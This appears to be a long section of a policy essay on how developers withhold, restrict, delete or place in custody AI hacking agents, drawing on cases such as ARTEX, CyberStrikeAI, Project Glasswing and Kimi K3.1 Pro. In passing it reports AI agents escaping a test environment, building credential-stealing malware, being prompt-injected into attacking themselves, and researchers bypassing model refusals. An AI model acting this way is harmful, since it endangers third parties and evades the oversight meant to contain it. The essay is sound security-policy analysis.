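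A record of the runs would have helped more than the prompts. Developers of harmless agents often leave it out too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A developer who withholds an agent can still publish transcripts of its runs, with the attack commands removed, alongside the tests. Editing the transcripts takes work, and a careless edit could leave in a usable exploit.

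### What "withheld" usually means

Fang and colleagues at least explained what they withheld and why, which is unusual. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented agents for attacking computer systems, and recorded what each disclosed about its code.

| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code published | 21 | 39% |
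| Code not published, but attack prompts printed in the paper | 6 | 11% |
| Code withheld, or access restricted, explicitly for security | 4 | 7% |
| Nothing about availability | 23 | 43% |

Of the 27 papers that released neither code nor prompts, 23 gave no reason. The researchers may have been cautious, but they may also have had unfinished code, plans for a company or no wish to answer questions from strangers. Withholding the code delays attackers whatever the reason. But defenders need an explanation, because without one they don't know whom to ask for access, what conditions they must meet or when the decision will be reconsidered.

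Thirty-one papers (57%) acknowledged that someone could misuse the agent, but only eight (15%) offered a concrete countermeasure. The countermeasures Happe and Cito counted were restricting access, reporting flaws or safeguard bypasses, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. By contrast, 91% of papers described how the researchers had protected their own experiment, for example by running the agent in a sandbox. Such precautions do nothing once somebody else has the code. Nine papers described bypassing a model's refusals, and none of them mentioned telling the model's provider. Only two papers warned that better models would make their agent more dangerous.

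Among papers that released code or prompts, 70% discussed misuse, compared with 44% of the others, and they more often gave defenders at least some general advice. The researchers who published were therefore not obviously more careless. But the groups are small, and the audit covers only what papers report, so it may have missed teams that warned OpenAI privately. Happe and Cito also wrote one of the two papers from which part of their search started, so they were partly auditing themselves and their own field.

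Most of the papers were written before the main security conferences tightened their ethics rules for 2026. All six conferences in the audit can now reject a paper that deals with ethics inadequately, but their requirements vary. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy always require a titled ethics section. USENIX also asks authors to identify everyone affected, weigh the benefits against the harms, explain why they went ahead, and list either their mitigations or the risks that remain. NDSS asks authors to anticipate harm from publishing the work as well as from doing it. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS cover ethics in a sentence or two.

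None of the seven requirements that Happe and Cito compared deals specifically with who may have the code. Happe and Cito suspect that authors will comply by writing longer discussions and that the gap between recognising misuse and preventing it will remain. A more useful rule could simply require every paper on an attacking agent to state what its authors have withheld, why, who may apply for it and when the authors will reconsider.

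### Choosing the recipients

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected less careful developers to have similar models soon. It therefore set up Project Glasswing to give defenders the model first. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Willison (2026), an outside commentator, wrote that the aim was to give the software industry time to prepare. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

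The arrangement works best when the recipient can repair what it finds. Happe and colleagues report, for example, that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, and that one Firefox release contained 271 fixes due to Mythos Preview. Mozilla has paid engineers and can send users an update within days. Many of the volunteers who maintain other software have neither advantage, which partly explains why so few of Glasswing's publicly recorded findings had led to a fix by November.

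Giving access only to selected partners usually fails the people who are left out. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable hacking ability, in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI could still refuse requests and close accounts, but the partners' lead over everyone else was much shorter than Anthropic might have hoped. Partners can also lose access. According to notices collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, a later model, Mythos 5, became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations once the US government approved.

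OpenAI has relied more on checking individuals. Its trusted-access programme for security work, which began in February 2026, asks people to prove who they are. In April it offered some of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security tasks. This approach can reach far more defenders than a list of partners. However, an identity check doesn't show what somebody will do with the model. The programme also helps only people who are approved before they need it, and Hugging Face had not been when it needed help in July.

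Happe and colleagues generally favour open weights but recommend that developers keep models with offensive hacking abilities closed and check customers' identities. They also worry that gatekeepers will shut people out unfairly. The firm has an easier job than Anthropic or OpenAI because it knows its clients, has contracts with them and can approve them before an emergency.

### Removing a capability

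Moonshot tried to make its newest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, less dangerous before releasing it to the public. Its staff noticed that the model got better at exploiting software during training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the training text and to security exercises in a later stage of trial-and-error learning. For the open-weight release, the company removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

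Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the unfiltered data. Each model had three attempts to write a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash 85.7%.

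The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. A model that programs well can still write exploits, probably because this takes much the same skill as finding and fixing a difficult bug. Someone with enough computing power could also train the released model on the missing material.

Moonshot did not want open weights to extend what any AI could do in hacking, and its main defence was that it judged K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This reasoning is sound if the comparison is right, but Moonshot made the comparison on its own private test. It also argued that open access helps people who check old code that nobody else reviews.

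The UK institute, AISI, has since tested both models independently. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two did about equally well on three new practice networks with stronger defences, and that neither completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners in June, and Moonshot's weights were public in November. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore gave Anthropic's partners about a five-month lead over anyone with the hardware to run K3.1 Pro.

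Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the filter, because few developers do. The firm could copy this method by removing the stored attack procedures from the agent and running both versions on the same practice machines, to see whether the removal makes a difference before relying on it. Making the agent ask a person to approve each step would be a poor substitute. Happe and colleagues point out that this prevents accidents by honest users but doesn't stop criminals, who will approve the attack.

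### What outside researchers need

If the public can't have the agent, a few outsiders need to examine it thoroughly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels of access for people who test AI models for a developer. The levels are meant for models, but they can also be applied to an agent's code, as in the last column.

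| Level | What evaluators of a model get | A rough equivalent for a hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They send requests and read the answers and reasoning, including from a version without refusals, and get basic information about training and safeguards | They run the agent on practice networks and read the full transcripts |
| 2 | They can also retrain the model on their own data, see the probabilities behind its answers and read how the developer tested it | They can also change the prompts, switch off safeguards and connect a different model |
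| 3 | They can also inspect and alter the model's internal workings, and read the full internal test reports | They can also read and alter all the code, including stored attack procedures |

The first level is enough to find obvious dangers, but a test that finds nothing may have missed something, and deeper access makes that less likely. The second level is probably the most important for an agent, because an agent's abilities depend heavily on the model it calls. If a developer lets evaluators test the agent only with last year's model, a reassuring result will soon be out of date.

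Charnock and colleagues think AI companies could offer the second level now without serious security risk. The third is more experimental, because they know of no case where outside evaluators have had it for a closed model. They based the levels on published information and a reading of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the levels are a proposal about what is appropriate, not a measurement of how much each reveals.

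The time evaluators have can matter as much as their access. The European code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In a week, people can try existing tests and familiar tricks, but they usually can't build a new test, find out why a run failed or repeat it often enough to rule out luck. A longer period takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a product, and the product may change before the evaluators finish.

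The problem is worse for an open-weight release, because nobody can act on a finding that comes after the weights are out. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, only 11 days later. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The British results for K3.1 Pro came out about a month after that model's weights.

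Evaluators also need the right to publish. Charnock and colleagues list confidentiality agreements among the ways to protect a company's secrets, which is fair for attack methods and source code. But if the agreement also covers the evaluators' conclusions, the company can release only the favorable ones. A fixed review period, perhaps 30 days, would let the developer correct errors and ask the evaluators to remove dangerous details. The evaluators could then publish, whatever the developer thought of their findings.

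Finally, people who are refused access, or lose it, need somewhere to appeal. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies promise not to sue, or suspend the accounts of, people who test their systems in good faith. They suggested that companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, or set up an appeals process with outside reviewers. A small firm could instead name one knowledgeable person it doesn't employ to hear appeals, and agree to give written reasons if it rejects that person's advice.

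### When developers choose their own critics

These arrangements let the developer decide who gets access. A company can choose evaluators who are friendly or who lack the skill to find much, and evaluators who want to be chosen again may soften their reports. Even honest evaluators can test only what the company allows. Critics therefore argue that restricted access only resembles the public scrutiny it replaces.

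Developers have good reason to be selective about who gets access, since a few of the people who ask for a hacking agent will be criminals. Chosen outsiders can also help test safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards and several versions of them to attack, which helped the institutes find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders with stable access to one version of a model can repeat the company's tests, which makes it harder for the company to report only its best runs.

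The reply is more convincing when evaluators find a problem than when they don't. A hand-picked evaluator's finding that an agent will attack systems outside its permitted network is as valuable as anyone else's, but if the evaluator finds nothing, readers have to wonder whether the developer excluded people who would have found something. A developer that wants people to believe a clean result should therefore let somebody else choose the evaluators, as Microsoft did when it had a biosecurity charity judge applications for its protein data. It should also publish how many applicants it turned away and why.

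Letting an outside body decide who gets access doesn't fully replace open access. The body can select on merit, but it will still tend to choose people with institutional backing, and some good security research comes from people without it. Withholding the agent therefore hinders some good research even when everyone behaves well.

### Securing what is withheld

Withholding code doesn't help if someone steals it or an employee publishes it by mistake, as happened with Claude Code. The safest way to share an agent is for a firm to run it for clients instead of sending them a copy. The firm can then check that a client owns the network it names, and run the agent on its own servers under rules the client can't remove. It can also stop a run. But the firm's records will then contain the client's security weaknesses, so the records become a target.

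Sending only the compiled program protects the source code less than it used to. In 1988, a skilled team needed more than a day to turn the Morris worm back into readable code. Happe and colleagues note that AI models can now do this kind of work, so the firm should assume that anyone with the program can get something close to its source.

Charnock and colleagues collect precautions from other industries for giving access to outsiders who must see the code itself. They include accounts that expire automatically, access to only the files a person needs, a record of what each visitor opened, and reading rooms on the company's premises. It also helps to split duties so that no one person can both approve a visitor and copy the files.

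The firm's own staff are a more likely source of leaks than visiting researchers. Programmers may paste code into a coding assistant run by another company, or keep old copies on a laptop. The firm should list every copy and backup, keep the attack procedures in a separate store that few people can open, and mark each recipient's version differently so that it can trace a leak. The agent should have no access to any of this, because an agent that can read its own repository and reach the internet could leak the code itself.

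How much protection withheld material needs depends on how much its secrecy matters. An ordinary private repository is enough for the scaffold if competent outsiders could rebuild it in a few days. Details of flaws that nobody has patched yet deserve much stronger protection.

### A release memorandum

The firm's written decision should fit on a page, so that a later reader can see what the firm believed and whether it is still true. The firm and its test results are invented.

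> Under its decision of 7 December 2026 on the network-testing agent, the firm will publish the practice machines, the scoring rules and a plain version of the scaffold. It will withhold the planning method, the stored attack procedures and the solutions to the tests. It has reported two previously unknown flaws to the makers of the software and removed them from all shared versions. The firm is withholding these parts mainly because the full agent helps beginners. In a trial with 40 beginners, 7 of the 20 who used it took over a practice machine, compared with 2 of the 20 who used the best public agent. The plain scaffold did no better than the public agent, with either a hosted or an open-weight model. The firm expects skilled groups to rebuild the planning method within about two months, so it doesn't count on keeping it from them. Twelve clients may run the full agent on the firm's servers,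 against networks they own, and two companies that write detection rules may read the code at the firm's office. A university will choose one research team, which will have 20 working days, the newest models and the right to publish its conclusions. An outside security researcher will hear appeals from anyone the firm refuses. The technical director will review the decision on 1 March 2027, because new models are likely by then. If the director can't give a current reason for a restriction, the firm will open that part to any security company that can prove its identity. The firm will reconsider sooner if a public agent matches the full one in the same trial, which would favour publishing the rest, or if clients start repairing most of what the agent finds within two weeks, which would favour wider access. It will also reconsider sooner if a new model makes the plain scaffold much more useful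 to beginners, which would favour holding back updates to it. Use of the agent on someone else's network would also prompt an early review and end that recipient's access. So would a leak of the withheld code, in which case the firm will warn its clients, the detection companies and the model providers the same day.

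## Deleting code that is already public

Suppose the firm publishes its full agent, and a month later the police find a copy on a criminal's server. The firm can delete its repository in under a minute, but by then copies may exist in half a dozen kinds of places, and deleting the original removes almost none of them.

### Where the copies are

| Copy | After the owner deletes the original | Who can remove it |
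|---|---|---|
| The original repository | Disappears from public view | Its owner or the hosting site |
| Forks on the same site | Stay online | Each fork's owner, or the site |
| Clones on people's own computers | Stay, usually with the project's whole history | Only the people who have them |
| Archives | Stay | The archive |
| Package mirrors | Usually stay | The mirror's operator |
| Container images | Stay, as do other images built on them | Whoever published the image, or the registry that hosts it |

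When an owner deletes a public repository, GitHub keeps the forks and makes one of them the new parent repository. It also stores a repository and its forks together, so parts of the deleted original can remain accessible through a fork. Making the repository private has a similar result, because the public forks stay public.

Some copies exist because people wanted published code to stay available even if its owner later deleted it. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, collects public source code for this reason. In 2016 a programmer deleted an 11-line component called left-pad from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and thousands of projects that automatically downloaded it stopped building. npm restored it within hours and then made deletion harder. Google runs a mirror for packages in Go, the language of both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. The mirror generally keeps any openly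 licensed package that someone has requested through it.

A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run, so it can preserve a copy of the code long after the source has been deleted. In 2024 programmers discovered that a contributor had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. The security company Binarly released a free detector within a day, according to Information Security Buzz. More than a year later, Binarly still found 35 images with the backdoor on Docker Hub, the largest public registry, and other people had built more images on top of them (The Hacker News' *Researchers Spot XZ Utils Backdoor in Dozens of Docker Hub Images* (2025)). A hacking agent's code would probably be harder to remove, because some people would want to keep it, while almost everybody wanted the backdoor gone.

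A hosting site can also disable a project without erasing it. In May 2026 GitHub disabled two Actions, small programs that other projects run automatically, after a worm compromised them. In September they became available again with the same malicious code (A'râbi, 2026, *Docker Security Dispatch*), without anyone having to upload anything new.

### The withdrawal of ARTEX

The developer of ARTEX, who uses the name Autumn-27, put it on GitHub under an open-source licence on 26 July 2026, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), which cites Censys. Other reports say it was released in August. Over the next ten weeks, ARTEX received perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and security companies linked it to attacks by state-backed hackers.

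In a statement dated 8 October, the developer denied any connection with the attacks. The developer said ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing, and that criminal use went against their intent. They would stop updating the project and make it closed source. The repository disappeared within about a day. GitHub shows the same "not found" page for deleted and private repositories, so outsiders can't tell whether the developer deleted the code or kept it, though "closed source" suggests they kept it.

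An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November it had over 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, roughly ten times as many stars as the original. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports these figures, along with Intezer's count of ARTEX's web consoles. The consoles are easy to recognise because every version, including the renamed ones, displays the same icon. In internet scans from 1 June to 24 November, Intezer found 8,427 consoles, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. The number of new consoles had risen from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

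The count overstates the number of consoles because it treats one that moves to a new address as two. Half the consoles were reachable for eight days or less, and many belonged to researchers and professional testers. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the data. That is far more than Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported for Censys in early November, probably because use had grown and the two companies' methods differ.

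Intezer's count shows that withdrawing the code didn't stop people who wanted ARTEX from getting it. The count doesn't quite support The Hacker News's claim that the withdrawal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and "the opposite happened", because use was already growing fast. Intezer's totals leave 831 consoles from before the withdrawal, and nearly all of them must have appeared in September and early October, since August added so few. News of the attacks then drew more attention to ARTEX, and its use might have grown just as much, or more, if the original had stayed online.

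The FBI drew the same conclusion in its alert of 13 November. Greig reports that it said forks, versions adapted for other languages, archived copies and a commercial edition were "ensuring continued availability to threat actors". The FBI and Google both mention the commercial edition, ARTEX PRO, without naming its seller. ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for tampering, examined 184 compiled copies and sorted them into 11 families of forks built on the same core. Some used new names, and some were behind harmless-looking page titles.

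Development continued after the developer decided to stop work. One fork is advertised as a continuously maintained version. In early December, Ransomfeed's *ARTEX Prompt Injection consente il dirottamento del worker di penetration testing* reposted a security notice that covers the English translation up to version 0.7.0.

### The withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI had been public for about ten months when ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it in late September 2026. On 26 November ThreatBook announced that it had permanently removed the free version from GitHub and similar sites. It said it did this because attackers around the world were using AI testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI, to attack at a speed and scale that had recently been unimaginable. It also told users to question the safety of any forks.

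The Hacker News reported four days later that independent forks were still online. A page that the Internet Archive saved on 10 October shows that the project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars, and it may have had more by the day of the removal.

ThreatBook is replacing the free tool with a closed edition that has more features and is available only to companies it has verified, as part of a product called RedAgents. The announcement therefore also served as advertising. ThreatBook gains if users of the free version become customers, and its warning about forks, though sensible, helps sales. ThreatBook may still be sincere about safety. Verifying customers is a form of structured access, and a company that had just bought a tool would probably not want its name in the next report of an attack. The new edition's protection depends on how strict the checks are, and the history of Cobalt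 Strike suggests that pirated copies will turn up anyway.

### Why some people won't remove their copies

Joseph Cox of 404 Media found several people still distributing ARTEX on GitHub and asked them about requests to take it down. The title of Cox (2026), *I'm not going to remove the repository*, comes from one of the replies. The headline of Cox's longer article quotes the obvious defence, that the code is already copied everywhere.

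This is a good argument for the owner of an obscure fork, since deleting one copy among thousands has no measurable effect. It is weaker for whoever runs the translation with 18,500 stars, because newcomers are likely to find that copy first. If it disappeared, an experienced user would switch to another fork in minutes, but a beginner would have to work out which of the others still worked and which were safe, and some would give up. And because every owner can make the same argument, all the copies stay online even if removing them together would have helped.

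A better argument for keeping a copy is that it can help defenders. Seven weeks after ARTEX was withdrawn, Kevin Joensen of the Danish firm Baldur Security ran it against his own company's website. His *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (2026) shows that a target can trick the agent into attacking itself and wasting its operator's money. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams have now demonstrated that a system under attack can run its own code inside the part of ARTEX that stores credentials. Both discoveries would have been harder to make if the withdrawal had worked.

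### The chance of removing every copy

CyberStrikeAI's forks allow a rough calculation. Suppose each of the 1,300 has a 99% chance of removal, independently of the rest. On average 1% of them, or 13, would remain. The chance that none remained would be:

0.99^1300 ≈ 0.000002

That is about two in a million. A 50% chance of removing them all would require about a 99.95% chance of removing each fork. Of the 6,900 forks of the ARTEX translation, about 69 would remain if each had a 99% chance of being removed.

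The calculation wrongly assumes that forks are deleted independently. GitHub can remove a whole family of forks in one decision, and if there were a 50% chance of that, the chance that no fork remained would be about 50% too. Other errors make the calculated chance too high. An owner who has decided to refuse will almost certainly not delete the fork voluntarily, whatever the average chance across owners. The number of forks can grow. On 20 November people were forking the ARTEX translation about every two minutes, which would add about 720 copies in a day. The calculation also leaves out clones, container images and copies on other sites.

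Thirteen surviving copies might also matter very little if they were old versions that nobody could find. Complete removal is unrealistic for code this popular, but partial removal can still help a developer who only wants to make the code harder to find.

### Three attempts at removal

When the source code of Claude Code leaked in spring 2026, Anthropic had a better chance than most of getting it removed. It owned the copyright, had never granted an open licence, and acted within about a day, and many of the copies were on one site, GitHub. GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories after receiving Anthropic's copyright notice. These included harmless forks of a repository that Anthropic had published on purpose, so Anthropic withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 forks.

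Copies still kept circulating, and the AI-written Python version no longer contained Anthropic's original text, which makes a copyright notice harder to use. Acting on a whole family of forks at once avoids having to pursue 1,300 owners separately, but it can also affect people who have done nothing wrong, as it did here.

Hugging Face had more success removing malware. On 24 November the security company JFrog found an account offering a fake language model whose files stole the passwords and keys of anyone who loaded it. An ARTEX agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had built the fake model and leaked its own operator's keys while testing it. Five hours after the first upload, the account came back under a new name with a second model, and the site showed no warning about it. But Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim,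 according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

Speed helped, but the removal probably succeeded mainly because nobody wants to keep a model they know is fake, so there was no community of users to put the models back online. People who download a hacking agent do want it, and some of them will upload it again.

Models that people want are a harder case for Hugging Face. The publication Transformer reported in November 2026 that the site had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, while thousands of altered models remained. Such marketing is easy to spot, and a site has good reason not to host an advertisement for crime. But removing one such model does little about others with blander descriptions that may be just as capable. Finding those would mean testing thousands of models, and many alterations have legitimate uses.

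### What a takedown can still do

After deletion, the original author stops updating the code, which matters most when few other people understand it. Fork owners can continue the work, as they have with ARTEX, and a better model improves even an abandoned scaffold. But the original author no longer adds new attack procedures, which are harder for an amateur to write than a new settings page.

A takedown also makes the code harder to find. Old links fail, installation guides stop working, and a search may lead to a dozen forks of uncertain quality. This should deter casual users more than criminals with a plan, and casual users include the opportunists whom a public release helps most. For ARTEX, the translation probably cancelled this effect because it gave newcomers an obvious replacement and removed the language barrier. CyberStrikeAI had no such replacement in the first few days after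 its removal, so it may be a better test of this effect.

The effect of deletion depends heavily on timing. If the firm notices its mistake within an hour, before anyone has forked the repository, deletion might remove the only public copy. After a year and 1,300 forks, it mostly ends updates. Somebody would also have to keep removing new copies. Lawfare compared police action against criminal servers to mowing the lawn, and the comparison fits code even better because anyone with a clone can republish the code for free.

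### What a takedown costs

A prebuilt package of ARTEX on Docker Hub contained a backdoor that let outsiders control the computer running it. The package had about 9,000 downloads, according to a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported by YAC News. Scans from 2 to 4 November found 62 exposed installations running it. Many downloads may have been automatic, or by people who never put the program online. The association found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

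A booby-trapped tool can harm innocent people even when criminals install it. Their copy holds passwords and files from their victims, and a backdoor gives those to a second criminal. An honest tester who installs the same copy exposes clients who had agreed only to a test.

The withdrawal may not have caused this, because people also put backdoors in copies of software that is still available. But withdrawing the code does make a bad copy harder to recognise, since there is no official version to compare it with. A container image's label doesn't help because, as Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* explains, anyone with permission to upload can point the same label at different contents. A digest, a fingerprint calculated from the exact contents, guarantees that the user gets the same file each time, but doesn't show that a trustworthy person built it. A developer who withdraws code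 could publish the digest of the last genuine version. This would help honest users and researchers avoid backdoored copies, but it would help criminals avoid them too.

Deletion can destroy evidence too. A fork copies the code and its history, but not the discussions in which users reported problems, asked for features or mentioned what they were doing. Developers' profiles can also contain clues. In January 2026, the original developer of CyberStrikeAI updated a GitHub profile to list an award from China's national vulnerability database, which the Ministry of State Security oversees. The developer later removed the award, and Team Cymru suspected this was an attempt to hide the connection. Researchers knew about the award only because they had seen the profile before the change. Before deleting a repository, its owner should save everything, including the discussions, and tell investigators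 that the copy exists.

The better a takedown works, the more defenders lose access to the code. Joensen could still test ARTEX in late November because copies were widespread. A more effective removal would have kept it from more criminals, but also from more defenders like him. A cautious company, such as a bank whose rules forbid software from unofficial sources, may lose access even when nobody else does. The owner can reduce this loss by continuing to give the code to security companies that ask for it.

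### Measuring the effect on attacks

The number of consoles does not show how many attacks there were. Neither does the number of AI agents reachable from the internet, which the Swiss NCSC says has almost doubled since October.

To measure whether withdrawing a tool reduced attacks, a researcher would need weekly counts of confirmed attacks with each tool for several months before and after the withdrawal. Similar tools that nobody withdrew, such as PentAGI and Cairn, could show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks with the withdrawn tool doubled from 50 to 100 a week, while attacks with the others tripled from 50 to 150. If attacks with the withdrawn tool would otherwise have tripled too, the withdrawal prevented about 50 attacks a week with that tool, even though attacks with it rose. Some of those attackers may have switched to the other tools,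 so the researcher would also have to check whether total attacks were lower than expected without the withdrawal.

After an FBI alert names a tool, investigators look harder for it, so they will attribute more attacks to it even if attackers use it no more than before. Reexamining old cases with the same detection rules would help show whether use has increased.

Companies that sell access to models may have the best data on the effect of a takedown. If an agent's requests have a recognisable pattern, a provider could count the accounts that use the agent each week and how many are new. A fall in new accounts would be fairly direct evidence that the takedown had put off beginners. The count would exclude anyone running an open-weight model at home, and a provider can't always tell a criminal from a tester. CyberStrikeAI's removal is recent enough for providers to start counting now.

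### Destroying code that nobody has published

Deletion is much more likely to work when the code has never left its owner. If a firm has three known copies and a backup, deleting all four may be enough. Proving that no other copy exists is harder, as the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials showed.

If the firm encrypts every copy from the start and keeps the key in one secure place, it can later destroy the key to make all the encrypted copies unreadable, even those in forgotten backups. Any copy that somebody has decrypted for daily work stays readable, so the method works best for material that people rarely open.

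Even if the code is destroyed completely, the programmers still know how they built the agent. Destroying the plain scaffold would therefore prevent theft of that copy but would hardly reduce what anyone can do. Destroying the planning method or the attack procedures would delay people for longer.

Some agents are worth keeping even though they are too dangerous to use. After the July attack on Hugging Face, outside researchers could examine OpenAI's models because the company still had them. If it had deleted them, the researchers would have had to rely on records, and nobody could have rerun the models to find out why they had left their test environment. A defender may also need a withheld agent later, for example to test detection rules after someone else has built a similar one.

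### Sealed custody

Custody means keeping an encrypted copy that nobody can open alone. The firm could store the file offline and divide the key using secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key can be split into five shares so that anyone with three of them can recover it, while someone with only two learns nothing about it. The shares might go to the firm's director, its lawyer, a university, a security company and a trusted individual.

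Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of leaking a share in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five leak is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 0.12%, compared with 5% if one person had the whole key. A thief would also need the encrypted file. The same calculation applies to losing shares, so the arrangement also protects against accidental loss. The independence assumption is again the weak point, because a single break-in could expose every share if all five holders work in the same office or use the same password manager.

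One reason to destroy a sealed archive of the code is that someone could steal it, and a thief may gain more from it in two years than today because the models that could run it are improving. Another is that the holders may keep finding new reasons to open it, as happened with the smallpox stocks. A sensible custody agreement would therefore state in advance who may ask for access and why, require the holders to record every opening, and set a date on which they destroy the key unless at least three of them sign a new reason to keep it.

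Most of the firm's code, including the plain scaffold, would not be worth the trouble of keeping in custody. The planning method and the transcripts of its tests would be worth keeping there if the firm stops selling the agent, because they would be hard to recreate and might help a later investigation. The firm should send details of any unpatched flaw to the software's maker before destroying anything, since erasing its own notes would leave the flaw in every copy of the software.

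## Who can order code withheld or removed

If the firm publishes its agent and later changes its mind, it can withdraw the code, as the owners of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI did. If the firm wants to keep the code online, a victim, a hosting site, a court or a government may still want it removed. Each of them has some power over some copies, but none can erase every copy.

| Who | Basis of the power | Reach | Main limits |
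|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Copyright and contracts | The owner's repository, and copies that break the licence or contract | An open licence permits most copies |
| Hosting site | The terms its users accept | Every copy on that site | Copies elsewhere |
| Court | A legal claim that somebody brings | The people and companies that the order binds | Borders, and free-speech rights in some countries |
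| Government | Laws on exports, online content and crime | People and companies under its jurisdiction | Courts, and copies abroad |

### Owners

An employer normally owns the code its programmers write at work, so the firm decides whether to publish it. If the firm releases an agent under a common open licence such as Apache 2.0, it permanently allows anyone to copy, change and pass on the agent. It can stop releasing new versions but can't make people delete the old one. Some AI licences forbid harmful uses, which gives the owner grounds to sue, but this is of little use against a criminal nobody can identify.

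The firm has more power over copies it sends out privately, because a contract can require clients to delete them on request. If the firm has a trademark, it could also object to a fork that poses as the official version, since GitHub accepts complaints about projects that use a company's name or logo misleadingly. The fork's owner could satisfy the complaint by choosing another name.

If someone uses the agent to attack a hospital, the hospital has none of these rights, but it can report the project to the site, go to the police or sue.

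### Hosting sites

GitHub's current rules on attack code grew out of a dispute over code that attacked software made by Microsoft, which has owned GitHub since 2018. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released emergency patches for four flaws in Exchange, its mail-server software. Eight days later at least ten hacking groups were exploiting the flaws, and tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. A Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, then posted code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws into an attack, though it needed corrections before it would run. GitHub removed the code within hours because attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

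Many researchers were angry because Microsoft had already published the patches and GitHub hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' products. Others thought it reckless to publish a nearly complete attack while so many servers were exposed. Someone else published a working version within days, so the removal can't have delayed attackers for long.

GitHub asked for public comment and revised its rules that June. It now explicitly allows dual-use security research, including exploits and malware samples. It forbids using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware to victims from a repository. If abuse of a dual-use project becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict the project to disrupt an attack that relies on distributing it through the site. It prefers to make visitors log in, and removes the project only as a last resort.

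Under these rules a hacking agent can stay on GitHub even if criminals run copies of it elsewhere. Read literally, the rules probably wouldn't have covered the Exchange code either, since the attackers weren't relying on GitHub to deliver it. GitHub can apply the rules without estimating how dangerous a program is. It therefore treats the first agent a novice can operate the same as the tenth, although the first may do far more harm.

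Hugging Face's policy bars content designed to produce code that damages computers or accesses them without authorisation. The company judges a model by where it came from, how its author handles it and how people use it. It can ask the author for better documentation, make users request access, or disable the model. In 2022 it first restricted and then disabled GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful forum posts. Because the author's stated purpose counts, Hugging Face would probably accept an agent the firm wrote for authorised testing, as would GitHub.

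### Courts and the right to publish code

In the early 1990s the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The court later withdrew the 1999 opinion, and the government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before a larger panel could rehear the case. *Bernstein v. United States* is therefore a weaker precedent than people often suggest.

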